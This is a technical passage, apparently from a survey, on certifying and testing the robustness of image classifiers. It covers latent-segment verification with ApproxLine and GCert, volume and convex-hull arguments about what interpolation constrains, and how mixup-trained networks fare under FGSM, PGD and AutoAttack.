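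In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) therefore draw the segment between codes produced by an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The segment runs from the code of a face photograph to the code of its mirror image. When the decoder works well, the points on this segment decode to images of the same head at intermediate angles.

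In pixel space these images form a bent chain of straight pieces. Many verifiers would enclose the chain in a convex set, since convex sets are easier to push through a network. But a convex set that contains two images also contains all their weighted averages, so even the tightest one includes the double exposure. The verifier then has to prove the property for a meaningless image that the classifier may well label differently. Mirman and colleagues give this as their reason for following the chain instead.

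Their objection applies to convex sets that span very different images. In a small ball around one photograph, every average still looks like that photograph, so the objection doesn't apply to the balls used for local robustness. It also concerns convexity in pixel space. A box of latent codes is convex too, but the decoder can map it to a strongly curved set of plausible images.

### ApproxLine

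The decoder followed by the classifier is one longer ReLU network, so ExactLine applies to it in principle, but the number of pieces is a problem. A decoder has to bend a straight line into a path through realistic images, and Mirman and colleagues observe that better decoders produce more pieces. Their verifier, ApproxLine, saves memory by replacing some pieces with boxes. It also weights each piece by its share of the latent segment.

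Their toy case begins with a chain in two dimensions. Its corners are (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. ApproxLine processes it as follows:

1. The first coordinate changes sign halfway along the first and third pieces. The ReLU layer therefore cuts each of them into two halves of weight 0.1, which makes six pieces in all.
2. The first five pieces are short and lie close together. ApproxLine replaces them with the smallest box that contains them, in which the first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box receives their total weight of 0.6.
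3. The last layer computes the scores of two classes. ApproxLine maps the endpoints of the remaining piece exactly and uses interval arithmetic to bound the scores over the box.
4. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box, so the weight of 0.6 counts in full. The remaining piece contains a point with scores of 2.75 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, so its weight of 0.4 does not count.

This proves that class 1 wins on at least 0.6 of the latent segment. Keeping all six pieces would give the same lower bound.

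ApproxLine can count part of the last piece instead of all or none of it. Points drawn evenly from the latent segment also fall evenly along each straight piece, so ApproxLine can cut the piece where the scores are equal and calculate exactly how much of it lies on the winning side. It can't do this with a box, because it records only the box's total weight, not where inside the box that weight lies. A box that straddles the decision boundary adds nothing to the lower bound and its full weight to the upper bound, so the gap between the bounds is the total weight of the straddling boxes.

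With no boxes, the method gives the same results as ExactLine. If it encloses the whole segment in one box at the start, it becomes ordinary interval arithmetic, which is fast but usually too loose to prove anything here. Between these extremes, ApproxLine builds boxes only on chains with more than 1,000 points, starting from runs of short pieces, and keeps the longest pieces exact.

The bounds are sound, so they hold with certainty. They concern a share of the length of a latent segment, rather than a share of volume as in a volume constraint.

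### Turning heads and added mustaches

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes such as "bald", "young" and "no beard". They trained an autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions on 64×64-pixel images. Its decoder has 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector has another 24,676. For each of 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they computed bounds on the share of the latent segment where the detector's prediction stays the same as at the start, then averaged over pairs and attributes. If a method ran out of memory or needed more than 60 seconds, they recorded the trivial bounds 0 and 1. They ran a second comparison on MNIST, using smaller networks on which the more precise convex relaxations would fit into memory.

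| Method | Kind of result | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine | Proof | Average gap below 0.002 in under 30 seconds | Less than half the time of exact analysis |
| Exact analysis | Proof | Often ran out of memory | Exact shares for all pairs |
| Sampling | 99.99% confidence | Often ran out of time | Not compared |
| Convex relaxations | Proof | Fastest, but proved nothing | Proved nothing |

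Part of ApproxLine's advantage comes from the test's memory limit and precision requirement. Exact analysis leaves no gap when it finishes, but on CelebA it ran out of the graphics card's 12 GB of memory. Sampling had to narrow its binomial confidence interval to less than 0.002, which takes nearly four million draws when the true share is near one half. An interval ten times as wide would need only about a hundredth as many. More memory would not have fixed the convex relaxations, because the set would still contain the meaningless averages. A verifier could reduce this problem by cutting the latent segment into many short parts and enclosing each separately, but that brings back much of the computation needed to track pieces.

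The head-turning test used one photograph and its mirror image. ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attribute readings stay constant and correct along the whole segment. The other eight are each wrong somewhere on the segment, so loose bounds did not cause the failed proofs. The upper and lower bounds on the average share of the segment with correct readings differed by less than 0.000003, and each computation took less than 50 seconds. These results are precise, but they cover only the path between two codes for a single face, so they can't show how the detector handles turning heads in general.

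In a separate test, Mirman and colleagues added a mustache to a photograph. They estimated the latent direction associated with the "mustache" label from the training images and moved the photograph's code along it. ApproxLine proved that the classifier's predictions for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed constant along the segment. The prediction for "no beard" changed, and ApproxLine bounded the share of the segment on which "no beard" holds between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

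The detector may have misclassified a mustache as a beard. It is also possible that the latent direction added some beard along with the mustache, since the two often occur together, in which case the change in the detector's output was correct. The bounds cannot show which explanation is right because they describe the decoder and the detector together. Mirman and colleagues therefore speak of consistency between the two networks, which tests one of them only if the user already trusts the other.

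### Beside the line

The proof covers only latent points on the segment. A 32-dimensional latent space has 31 independent directions that lead away from the segment, and if the light or expression changes slightly as a head turns, the latent point will usually move along some of them. ApproxLine's certificate does not cover such a path, however close it stays to the segment. It also does not cover small pixel changes that take an image off the decoded path, or the original photographs, which the decoder reproduces only approximately.

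*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the verifier, called GenProve. Yuan and colleagues question whether its segments contain the intended images. For example, interpolating between two faces at different angles might also change the person's apparent gender, and a path between an image and a copy rotated by 30° might pass through one rotated by 90°. GenProve also needs images of both the start and end states, such as the same dog standing and lying down.

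Their framework, GCert, retrains the generator, the network that turns latent codes into images, to avoid these problems. It represents different changes, such as rotation and scaling, by perpendicular latent directions, so that moving along one should not affect the others. The retraining also shortens the paths that latent segments trace in image space, which discourages sudden jumps and detours. GCert then certifies the segment that starts at an image's code and follows one direction up to a chosen limit. This proves what the classifier does on that segment, but whether the segment contains every intended image and no others depends on how well the retraining worked. GCert also can't certify kinds of change that were absent from the generator's training data.

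Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, extend verification from segments to whole boxes of latent codes. They point out another weakness of placing a decoder in front of the classifier. If the decoder can't reproduce some variation, verification may wrongly indicate that the variation doesn't affect the classifier. Pushing the input set through the decoder also takes a lot of computation.

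Hanspal and Lomuscio's method removes the decoder from the proof. It divides the classifier into early layers, which extract features from the image, and final layers, which choose the class. An added invertible encoding layer turns the features into a latent code of the same length. To check a latent box, the verifier runs the box backwards through the encoding layer and then forwards through the final layers. They use the decoder only to train the encoding and to display counterexamples. They acknowledge that a latent box may include images without the intended variation or miss some that have it, and they measure this with separate tests.

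A latent box also covers different sets of images in the two designs. With a decoder, a 32-dimensional box produces at most a 32-dimensional set of images, which has no volume in a pixel space of 12,288 dimensions. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's design, the proof covers every image whose code falls inside the box. If the box extends around an image's code in every latent coordinate, the proof also covers all small enough pixel changes to that image, because the encoder is continuous. The proof does not determine how small those changes must be.

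## Why segments leave most of a region unconstrained

A classifier can meet mixup's target at every point on every segment between its training inputs and still be wrong almost everywhere else. The simplest example uses three points in a plane.

### A triangle with perfect edges

In a triangle with two corners of class A and one of class B, every point is a weighted average of the corners, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the A corners and λ₃ on the B corner. Mixup trains on the three edges, where its target probability for class B is λ₃. The linear rule p(B) = λ₃ extends this target to the whole triangle. At the centre, where all three weights are 1/3, it gives class B a probability of 0.33 and so predicts A.

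Now compare the function

p(B) = λ₃ + 13.5 · λ₁λ₂λ₃

On an edge, at least one weight is zero, so the product vanishes, p(B) equals λ₃, and the mixup loss is the same as for the linear rule. At the centre, the product is 1/27, so p(B) = 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83 and the prediction is B. The function stays between 0 and 1 throughout the triangle, so it is a valid probability. It assigns about 60% of the triangle to class B, while the linear rule assigns a quarter.

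A ReLU network can do the same if we replace the last term with 1.5 times the smallest of the three weights, which is also zero on the edges and 1/2 at the centre. ReLU units can compute a minimum, because min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0). ExactLine would correctly prove that this network predicts the intended class all along the edges.

For any finite set of training points in two or more dimensions, a point z that lies on no segment between them is some distance ρ > 0 from the nearest segment. Adding a bump that is zero outside the ball of radius ρ around z changes the classifier near z but leaves its outputs on all segments unchanged. Perfect behaviour on the segments therefore doesn't determine the class at z.

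This limit applies even to theorems about perfect mixup training. The supplement to *Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models* defines the thickness of a decision boundary as the length of segment on which the difference between two class probabilities stays within a given window. For windows of a fixed width, a function that matches mixup's target on every segment maximizes the smallest thickness. The triangle function matches the target, so it also achieves this maximum. The supplement notes that a function can swing back and forth between the classes several times along a segment and still reach the same thickness.

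### The share of a ball near any segment

The triangle doesn't show how large the unconstrained part is. Segments have no volume, so it is more useful to measure how much of a region lies near one.

Thicken a segment of length ℓ by a distance r in all directions. The result is a tube with rounded ends. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, state the general formula for thickened convex sets, known as the Steiner formula. For a segment in d dimensions it gives

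volume = ℓ · r^(d−1) · V(d−1) + r^d · V(d)

where V(k) is the volume of the k-dimensional ball of radius 1. The first term is the cylinder and the second is the two end caps, which together make one ball.

Suppose n points lie in a ball of radius 1. They form N = n(n−1)/2 segments, none longer than 2. Adding up the tubes and dividing by the volume of the ball gives

share within r of any segment ≤ N · (2 · r^(d−1) · V(d−1)/V(d) + r^d)

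The sum counts overlaps more than once, so it is an upper bound. It holds wherever the n points lie.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so N is about 1.25 billion and V(d−1)/V(d) is about 22.1. At r = 0.9, the factor r^(d−1) is about 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. The bound is then 1.7 × 10⁻¹³⁰, so less than 10⁻¹²⁹ of the ball's volume lies within 0.9 of any segment.

This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. A ball of radius 0.9 holds only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Replacing the 50,000 points with all the segments between them raises the bound on the covered share by a factor of more than a million, but the share remains negligible.

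In 30 dimensions, with r = 0.5 and the same number of points, V(d−1)/V(d) is 2.20, r^(d−1) is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, and the bound is 11.4. No share can exceed 1, so the calculation can't determine whether the tubes fill the ball. At r = 0.4, the bound falls to 1.7% of the ball.

| Dimensions | Bound is 1% at r = | Bound reaches 1 at r = |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
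| 3,072 | 0.990 | 0.992 |

The relevant number is therefore the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set of natural images. If that set were a flat 30-dimensional slice of pixel space, the row for 30 dimensions would apply to it. The row for 3,072 would still apply to a worst-case constraint on a ball of pixel changes, because the ball extends in every direction, including those in which natural images don't vary. However, the set of real images is curved, and the cross-fades on a segment between two photographs generally fall outside it.

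### Test images and the convex hull of the training set

A uniform ball is a poor model of photographs, but real test images can be checked directly against the convex hull of the training set. The hull contains every weighted average of training images, including every segment between two of them, so a test image outside the hull lies on no such segment.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images lie in the convex hull of their training sets. An image is outside the hull if a hyperplane separates it from all the training images. Every test image in both datasets was outside. The same was true after a wavelet transform, which re-expresses an image as patterns at several scales, and in the 64 features that a trained ResNet extracts from CIFAR-10 images.

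Yousefzadeh then measured how far the test images were from the hull by searching for the weighted average of training images closest to each one. With brightness values from 0 to 255, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 from the hull, compared with an average distance of 4,838 between two training images. For one test image, the closest point of the hull was a weighted average of 26 training images, whereas a point on a segment combines only two. Shuffling the pixel values made the distances much larger, so the hull is closer to real test images than to unrelated data.

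Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, studied how hull membership depends on dimension. They reduced the images of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet to between 1 and 147 values, by cropping or by shrinking them. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more values, and became negligible well before they reached full resolution. They also took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which describes each image by 512 features, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. These are the shares of test images inside the hull:

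| Dataset | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The steep fall between 10 and 30 features agrees with theory. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the hull of points drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions begins to contain new points once about e^(d/2) points have been drawn. With 50,000 points, the threshold is at about 22 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, reaching it would take about 10⁶⁶⁷ points.

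For points spread uniformly over a ball, the two papers give conflicting thresholds. Balestriero and colleagues quote 2^(d/2)/d points, citing a 1988 paper by Bárány and Füredi. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues prove that the number grows faster than any exponential, roughly like d^(d/2). They can't both be right, because the chance that a new uniform point falls in the hull equals the hull's expected share of the ball. The proof supports the higher figure, and the lower one may belong to a related question that Balestriero and colleagues also discuss, namely when random points stop all being corners of their own hull. The difference doesn't matter for images, because even the lower threshold is about 10⁴⁵⁹ points in 3,072 dimensions.

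A point outside the hull can still be close to a segment. If 1,000 training points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, any new point on the circle lies outside their hull but within 0.000005 of one of its edges. Balestriero and colleagues found that when data came from a one-dimensional curve, keeping test points inside the hull required exponentially more data as the curve bent through more dimensions. When the data stayed in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the amount needed. Hull membership therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, while the distance to the nearest training point depends much more on the intrinsic dimension.

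Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that distance to the training data is a better measure than hull membership. The study used an autoencoder to compress the activities of the 128-unit last hidden layer in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Four or eight dimensions were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and almost all test images then fell inside the hull of the training set. With 16 dimensions only about half did, so images inside the hull could be compared with those outside. In most of the networks tested, distance to the nearest training example predicted whether an image would be classified correctly, but hull membership did not predict this reliably.

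One objection is that compression can move points into the hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight standard dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional pictures no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is less arbitrary because it preserves the network's accuracy. Yousefzadeh and Mollick's *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) replies to such arguments that test images are still considerably far from the hull in the feature space too. The disagreement is partly about words. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that extrapolation in the hull sense can still be interpolation along the curved set on which the data lie.

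The choice of space matters for mixup because it trains on straight lines between images in pixel space, not between their compressed codes. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is a good reason to care about distance, but it doesn't mean that test images are any closer to the segments mixup samples.

### How far a Lipschitz constant carries a margin

One could object that neural networks don't behave like the triangle function. If a network's output changes slowly, its behaviour on a segment also restricts its behaviour nearby, but guaranteeing this requires a limit on how fast the output can change.

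A function s has Lipschitz constant L if

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Let s be the lead of one class over its closest rival, and suppose that this lead, the margin, is m at some point of a segment. At distance t from that point, the lead is still at least m − L·t. The predicted class therefore can't change within a distance of m/L. If L limits each class score separately, two scores can move towards each other and the safe distance is m/(2L).

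In a triangle with sides of length 1, the centre lies 0.289 from the midpoint of the edge between the two A corners, where p(B) is zero. If p(B) has Lipschitz constant L, it can be at most 0.289·L at the centre. Predicting B there requires a probability above 0.5, and hence an L above 1.73. The linear rule has an L of only 1.15. Showing that L is 1.73 or less would rule out the error at the centre, but mixup's loss doesn't guarantee this limit.

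Mixup's target also leaves little margin where the classes meet. On a segment from class A to class B, the lead is |2λ − 1|, which falls from 1 at the ends to zero at the midpoint, and the safe zone around the segment narrows with it to zero width. At the ends, the safe distance is at most half the segment's length, because the lead of A over B has to fall from 1 to −1 along the segment. For two CIFAR-10 images of different classes at the average distance of 4,838, that limit is 2,419. The test image farthest from the hull is about 3,500 away from it, so even by this favourable estimate the image lies outside every segment's safe zone. Closer pairs of different classes force L to be larger and the safe distance smaller.

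In high dimensions, a Lipschitz constant L lets a training point guarantee the class in a ball around it, but the segments between training points add little to that guarantee. Consider a ball of radius R around a training image in the CIFAR-10 setting, and suppose the network meets mixup's target exactly, so that the margin is 1 at the image and no larger anywhere on the segments. If 1/L is at least R, the image alone guarantees the class throughout the ball. If 1/L is less than 0.9R, the tube bound applies. Some segments extend beyond the ball, but allowing for them at most doubles the bound, so all 1.25 billion segments together guarantee the class on less than 10⁻¹²⁹ of the ball. The segments can help substantially only if 1/L is between 0.9R and R.

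Attacks show that the safe distance is short for ordinary networks. The ordinarily trained network of Robey and colleagues misclassified almost all test images after PGD changed each brightness value by at most 8/255. Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 443 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 9% of the average distance between two training images. For almost every correctly classified test image, the true distance to the decision boundary, and therefore any valid m/L, is less than 443.

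But L reflects the steepest direction, and most directions are much less steep. The same network, for example, passed the volume constraint for most test images. So smoothness is a much better argument for a volume constraint than for a worst-case constraint.

A Lipschitz argument can give a useful guarantee in a network's feature space. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, examined the 64 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Only a linear layer and a normalization of the scores follow, so the distance to the nearest boundary can be computed exactly. The Lipschitz constant is also at most the largest singular value of the linear layer's weight matrix, which is 6.122 here. For the first test image, a cat, the nearest boundary was 2.546 away. Every valid feature vector within that distance is also classified as a cat,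 and the ball contains 437 training images and 69 test images. The guarantee doesn't determine the size of a safe ball in pixel space, because the earlier layers can turn a small pixel change into a large change in the features.

### Stronger smoothness still leaves lines free

Lipschitz continuity is a weak kind of smoothness, and stronger kinds allow predictions much farther from the data. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study this for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. The usual guarantee bounds the test error by the training error plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. If training inputs fill a d-dimensional box with sides of length 1 and test inputs fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, that distance grows like δ√d. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so the guarantee becomes useless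 in high dimensions unless δ is very small.

Adcock and colleagues assume that the target function is holomorphic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, and that there are limits on how strongly it depends on each coordinate. They prove that under these assumptions, a model fitted to random samples from one box can become arbitrarily accurate on a larger box as the number of samples grows. This holds even if all the test inputs lie outside the training box.

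This assumption rules out the local bump described earlier, since a power-series function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. But it doesn't rule out the triangle function, because the term 13.5·λ₁λ₂λ₃ is a polynomial, which satisfies the assumption, and is zero on all three edges. For more training points, multiplying together one linear expression per segment, each zero along its segment, gives a polynomial that is zero on every segment but not everywhere. So even under this assumption, knowing a function on all the segments does not determine it elsewhere, although knowing it throughout a small region would. Controlling it away from the segments would still require limits on its size and steepness.

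### Which function does training choose?

An architecture and training procedure tend to produce some functions rather than others. Among the functions that fit the segments, this inductive bias may favour one close to the linear rule. Analyses that treat mixup as a penalty on gradients depend on this kind of smoothness. Whether the bias is strong enough has to be tested by experiment.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes one way for control to spread beyond a segment. A training step on one input changes the network's parameters, which also changes the output at other inputs that depend on the parameters in a similar way. Training on a mixed image can therefore influence predictions away from its segment. The paper reports a test in which a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits had to classify printed ones. Accuracy was higher where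 this similarity to the training data was stronger, but the network recognized some digits poorly. The correlation supports the mechanism, but the failures show that it can't be relied on for inputs that a person would find similar.

The training procedure also affects where the boundaries fall. In the earlier study of convex hulls, Yousefzadeh used three procedures to train a ReLU network with 30 hidden units, just enough to separate two classes in the plane. The three resulting networks fitted all the points, but their boundaries differed somewhat both inside and outside the hull. With 50 to 200 units, there were more separate boundaries in both places. In *Over-parameterization*, a work in progress, Yousefzadeh (2022) argues that a polynomial of high enough degree can stay almost unchanged inside the hull while taking infinitely many forms outside it.

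Training can also produce a boundary that leaves very little room. In a toy experiment in the boundary-thickness supplement, two classes of points form a chessboard of 81 squares with gaps of 0.6, placed in a 100-dimensional space with added noise. A network trained on these points learned the chessboard pattern. When each square was shifted up or down by 0.05 along a third axis, the network instead separated the classes along that axis, with a boundary inside the tiny gap. This shows that a network doesn't always put its boundary in the widest gap available, though the experiment used ordinary training and so doesn't show what mixup would do.

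A comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that control spreads more reliably between features than between pixels. In the 2022 study of feature spaces, Yousefzadeh moved each test image to the closest point of the training hull. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33% in pixel space but did not change in feature space. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pixel averages no longer looked like the original objects. Only 27% of the training images that made up the closest points in pixel space had the same class as the test image, compared with 78% in feature space. Even so, a smoothness argument in pixel space needs correct answers on test images to go with correct answers at the nearest averages of training images, and here they often did not.

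## How interpolation-trained classifiers behave off the segments

Mixup's target constrains a network only on the segments between training images, but a trained network might still behave well elsewhere. Attacks on test images directly test this, because no CIFAR-10 test image lies on one of these segments. In the experiments below, mixup-trained networks resist many one-step attacks and do better on rotated or rescaled images, but they don't withstand attacks that take more steps.

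### Mixing hidden states

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, apply mixup to the activations inside a network as well as to pixels. One training step runs as follows:

1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set, which may include the input.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Average the two batches of activations, and their labels, with the same weight λ.
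4. Run the averaged activations through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update every layer, including those before the mixing.

Mixing only at the input is ordinary mixup. Updating the early layers lets the network rearrange its hidden states so that segments with conflicting soft labels no longer cross. Verma and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network can fit every soft label exactly if the dimension of the hidden layer is at least the number of classes minus one, and that a linear function after the mixing layer is then sufficient.

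In this ideal solution, each class spreads in fewer directions. With ten classes and a 12-unit layer, a class can vary in only three directions. Networks trained on MNIST showed a similar flattening. Verma and colleagues measured the spread of each class by its singular values, one for each direction. The sum of all but the largest was 78.67 after ordinary training, 66.89 after mixup and 40.98 after Manifold Mixup.

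The theorem concerns the hidden states of training images, so it doesn't prevent the early layers from sending a slightly altered image to another class's part of the hidden space. Many mixed states also correspond to no image. In the standard form of the ResNet-18 used here, the first block turns 3,072 pixel values into 65,536 activations. The states that images can produce therefore form a subset with at most 3,072 dimensions, and a straight line between two of them will generally leave it.

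Manifold Mixup improved accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the error was 4.83% with ordinary training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with Manifold Mixup.

### One gradient step and many

Verma and colleagues also attacked their networks with FGSM, using each network's own gradients. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a wider network for SVHN. They quote the figures in the last row from Mądry and colleagues, who used a different network.

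| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.32% | – | 21.49% |
| Mixup | 71.51% | 40.7% | 56.98% |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50% | 44.96% | 65.91% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 56.10% | – | 72.80% |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixing appear more robust than adversarial training. But Verma and colleagues found that Manifold Mixup gave no significant improvement against PGD and other multi-step attacks, which search longer and found the adversarial examples that were still inside the ball.

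They had expected this, because interpolation covers few of the directions around a data point. Each CIFAR-10 training image is an endpoint of 49,999 segments. By a rough calculation, a random direction in pixel space has a more than 95% chance of making an angle of more than 85° with every one of them. An attacker doesn't choose a direction at random, but can choose any direction that the segments miss.

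The FGSM gain is still evidence that mixup changes a network off the segments, since the test images lie on none of them. Mixup may produce the gain by moving the decision boundary away from the image in the direction of the gradient, or by turning the gradient away from the nearest errors. Only the first makes the network more robust, and only in that direction.

### When the gradient misleads the attack

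In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but attacks that follow the gradient tend to miss them.

Verma and colleagues checked for masking by running PGD with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should eventually defeat any classifier, since it could turn every image plain grey. After 200 steps, accuracy was 1% for the mixup network and 0% for Manifold Mixup. They took this as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their FGSM results.

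Gomes tested a range of CIFAR-10 networks, and the results suggest that this check is too weak to be conclusive. The table shows three of the networks. All attacks except the unbounded one used a radius of 8/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Unbounded PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGSM examples of radius 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
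| Adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues | 68.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |

The FGSM-trained network passes the unbounded check, but its accuracy is higher under FGSM (77.0%) than on unmodified images (71.0%), and it falls to zero under PGD. Gomes therefore treats a large gap between accuracy under one-step and stronger attacks as another sign of masking. Mixup has such a gap, but so does an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the same study, which fell from 43.0% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD. So we can't tell from the gap alone how much of mixup's FGSM gain comes from masking.

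The evidence is clearer for Adversarial Interpolation, a training method that Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu proposed in 2020. Its accuracy is only slightly lower under PGD than under FGSM, so comparing those two attacks would not reveal the problem. However, its accuracy falls to 39.0% under AutoAttack and 4.0% under unbounded PGD. Doubling the PGD radius to 16/255 lowers its accuracy only from 73.5% to 70.0%, while the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network falls from 65.0% to 37.0%.

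The remaining 39.0% is well above the score of an undefended network, so Adversarial Interpolation may provide some real robustness, but the true figure could be lower. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested attacks by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attacks could find it. The attack from AutoAttack that had broken Adversarial Interpolation did not pass this test reliably, and the researchers consider it unlikely to be the best attack on that method.

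### Rotated and rescaled images

Many inputs differ from the training data even though no adversary chose them. Verma and colleagues trained networks on unmodified CIFAR-100 images, then tested them on images they had sheared, rescaled or randomly rotated in either direction.

| Test images | Ordinary | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by up to 20° | 52.96% | 55.55% | 60.08% |
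| Rotated by up to 40° | 33.82% | 37.73% | 42.13% |
| Zoomed out (140% rescale) | 19.34% | 41.81% | 45.29% |
| Zoomed in (60% rescale) | 12.68% | 13.75% | 11.49% |

These are gains on inputs away from the segments. Manifold Mixup did best on most of the deformations, although it fell slightly below ordinary training on strongly zoomed-in images. The scores are averages over a test set, so the network could still misclassify a particular image at some rotation.

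In a test with artificial digits, the benefit of mixup depended heavily on which lines between training examples were used. Verma and colleagues trained networks to tell a "1" from a "7". The training digits leaned by at least 50° to one side or the other, while the test digits leaned by at most 30°. Ordinary training gave 63.05% accuracy and pixel mixup 66.09%. Mixing the factors that generate the images, such as the angle, gave 99.06%.

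Averaging the pixels of two leaning digits superimposes them, but averaging their angles gives a digit that stands more upright, much like the test images. This case is idealized because the experimenters knew the right factors. Verma and colleagues don't claim that a network's hidden layers recover them.

### Mixing again at test time

*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) tries to make a mixup-trained network more robust by mixing its test inputs too. The method mixes each test image with a clean image, giving the test image a fixed weight λ, and classifies the result. It repeats this with 30 clean images and averages the predictions. If an attacker has added a change δ to the test image, each mixed image contains only λδ, combined with a different clean image. The method relies on the network's output being close to linear between images, so that the original class can still be identified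 from the averaged prediction.

Pang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a radius of 8/255. The clean images came from classes other than the one the network first predicted. In the table, "interpolated adversarial training" combines mixup with adversarial training by mixing images after attacking them.

| Network | Unmodified images | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
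| Mixup | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Mixup, with test-time mixing | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| Ordinary training, with test-time mixing | 81.6% | 6.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training, with test-time mixing | 84.2% | 63.3% |

The mixup network's accuracy was only 3.1% under a long search, which confirms its weakness. Test-time mixing helps it more than the ordinary network, so the extra linearity from mixup seems to matter. But one of the random image transformations that Pang and colleagues used for comparison raised the same mixup network to 28.3%, with similar accuracy on unmodified images. A version of their method that first tries to detect attacks did only slightly better, at 30.7%.

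All these figures come from attacks on the network alone, without the test-time mixing. An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the averaged prediction instead. Pang and colleagues ran such an adaptive attack and still found some improvement from their method.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues later found a stronger adaptive attack that left Mixup Inference no better than standard PGD adversarial training, according to *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021). Zimmermann and colleagues list Mixup Inference among 13 published defences for which better attacks reduced the measured robust accuracy by at least 12%. Even the improved attack on Mixup Inference didn't pass their test of attack strength, and its developers had said it could be stronger.

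### Mixing inside adversarial training

Mixing has worked better as an addition to adversarial training. Bunk and colleagues compared several ways to combine the two. One method mixes two images and then searches the box around the result for the most damaging change. Another attacks both images before mixing them. Their own method moves both images within the boxes around them and adjusts the mixing weight to make the prediction at the mixed point as wrong as possible. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, using boxes of radius 8/255.

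| Training | Unmodified images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack (reduced version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Joint search | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The joint search gains 4.2 percentage points over adversarial training under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack. The full version of AutoAttack gave almost the same result, 48.6%, so the smaller gain appears to be real. On a larger network, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.99% to 52.69%, though variation between training runs could account for part of that increase. The two simpler combinations did slightly worse under AutoAttack than adversarial training alone.

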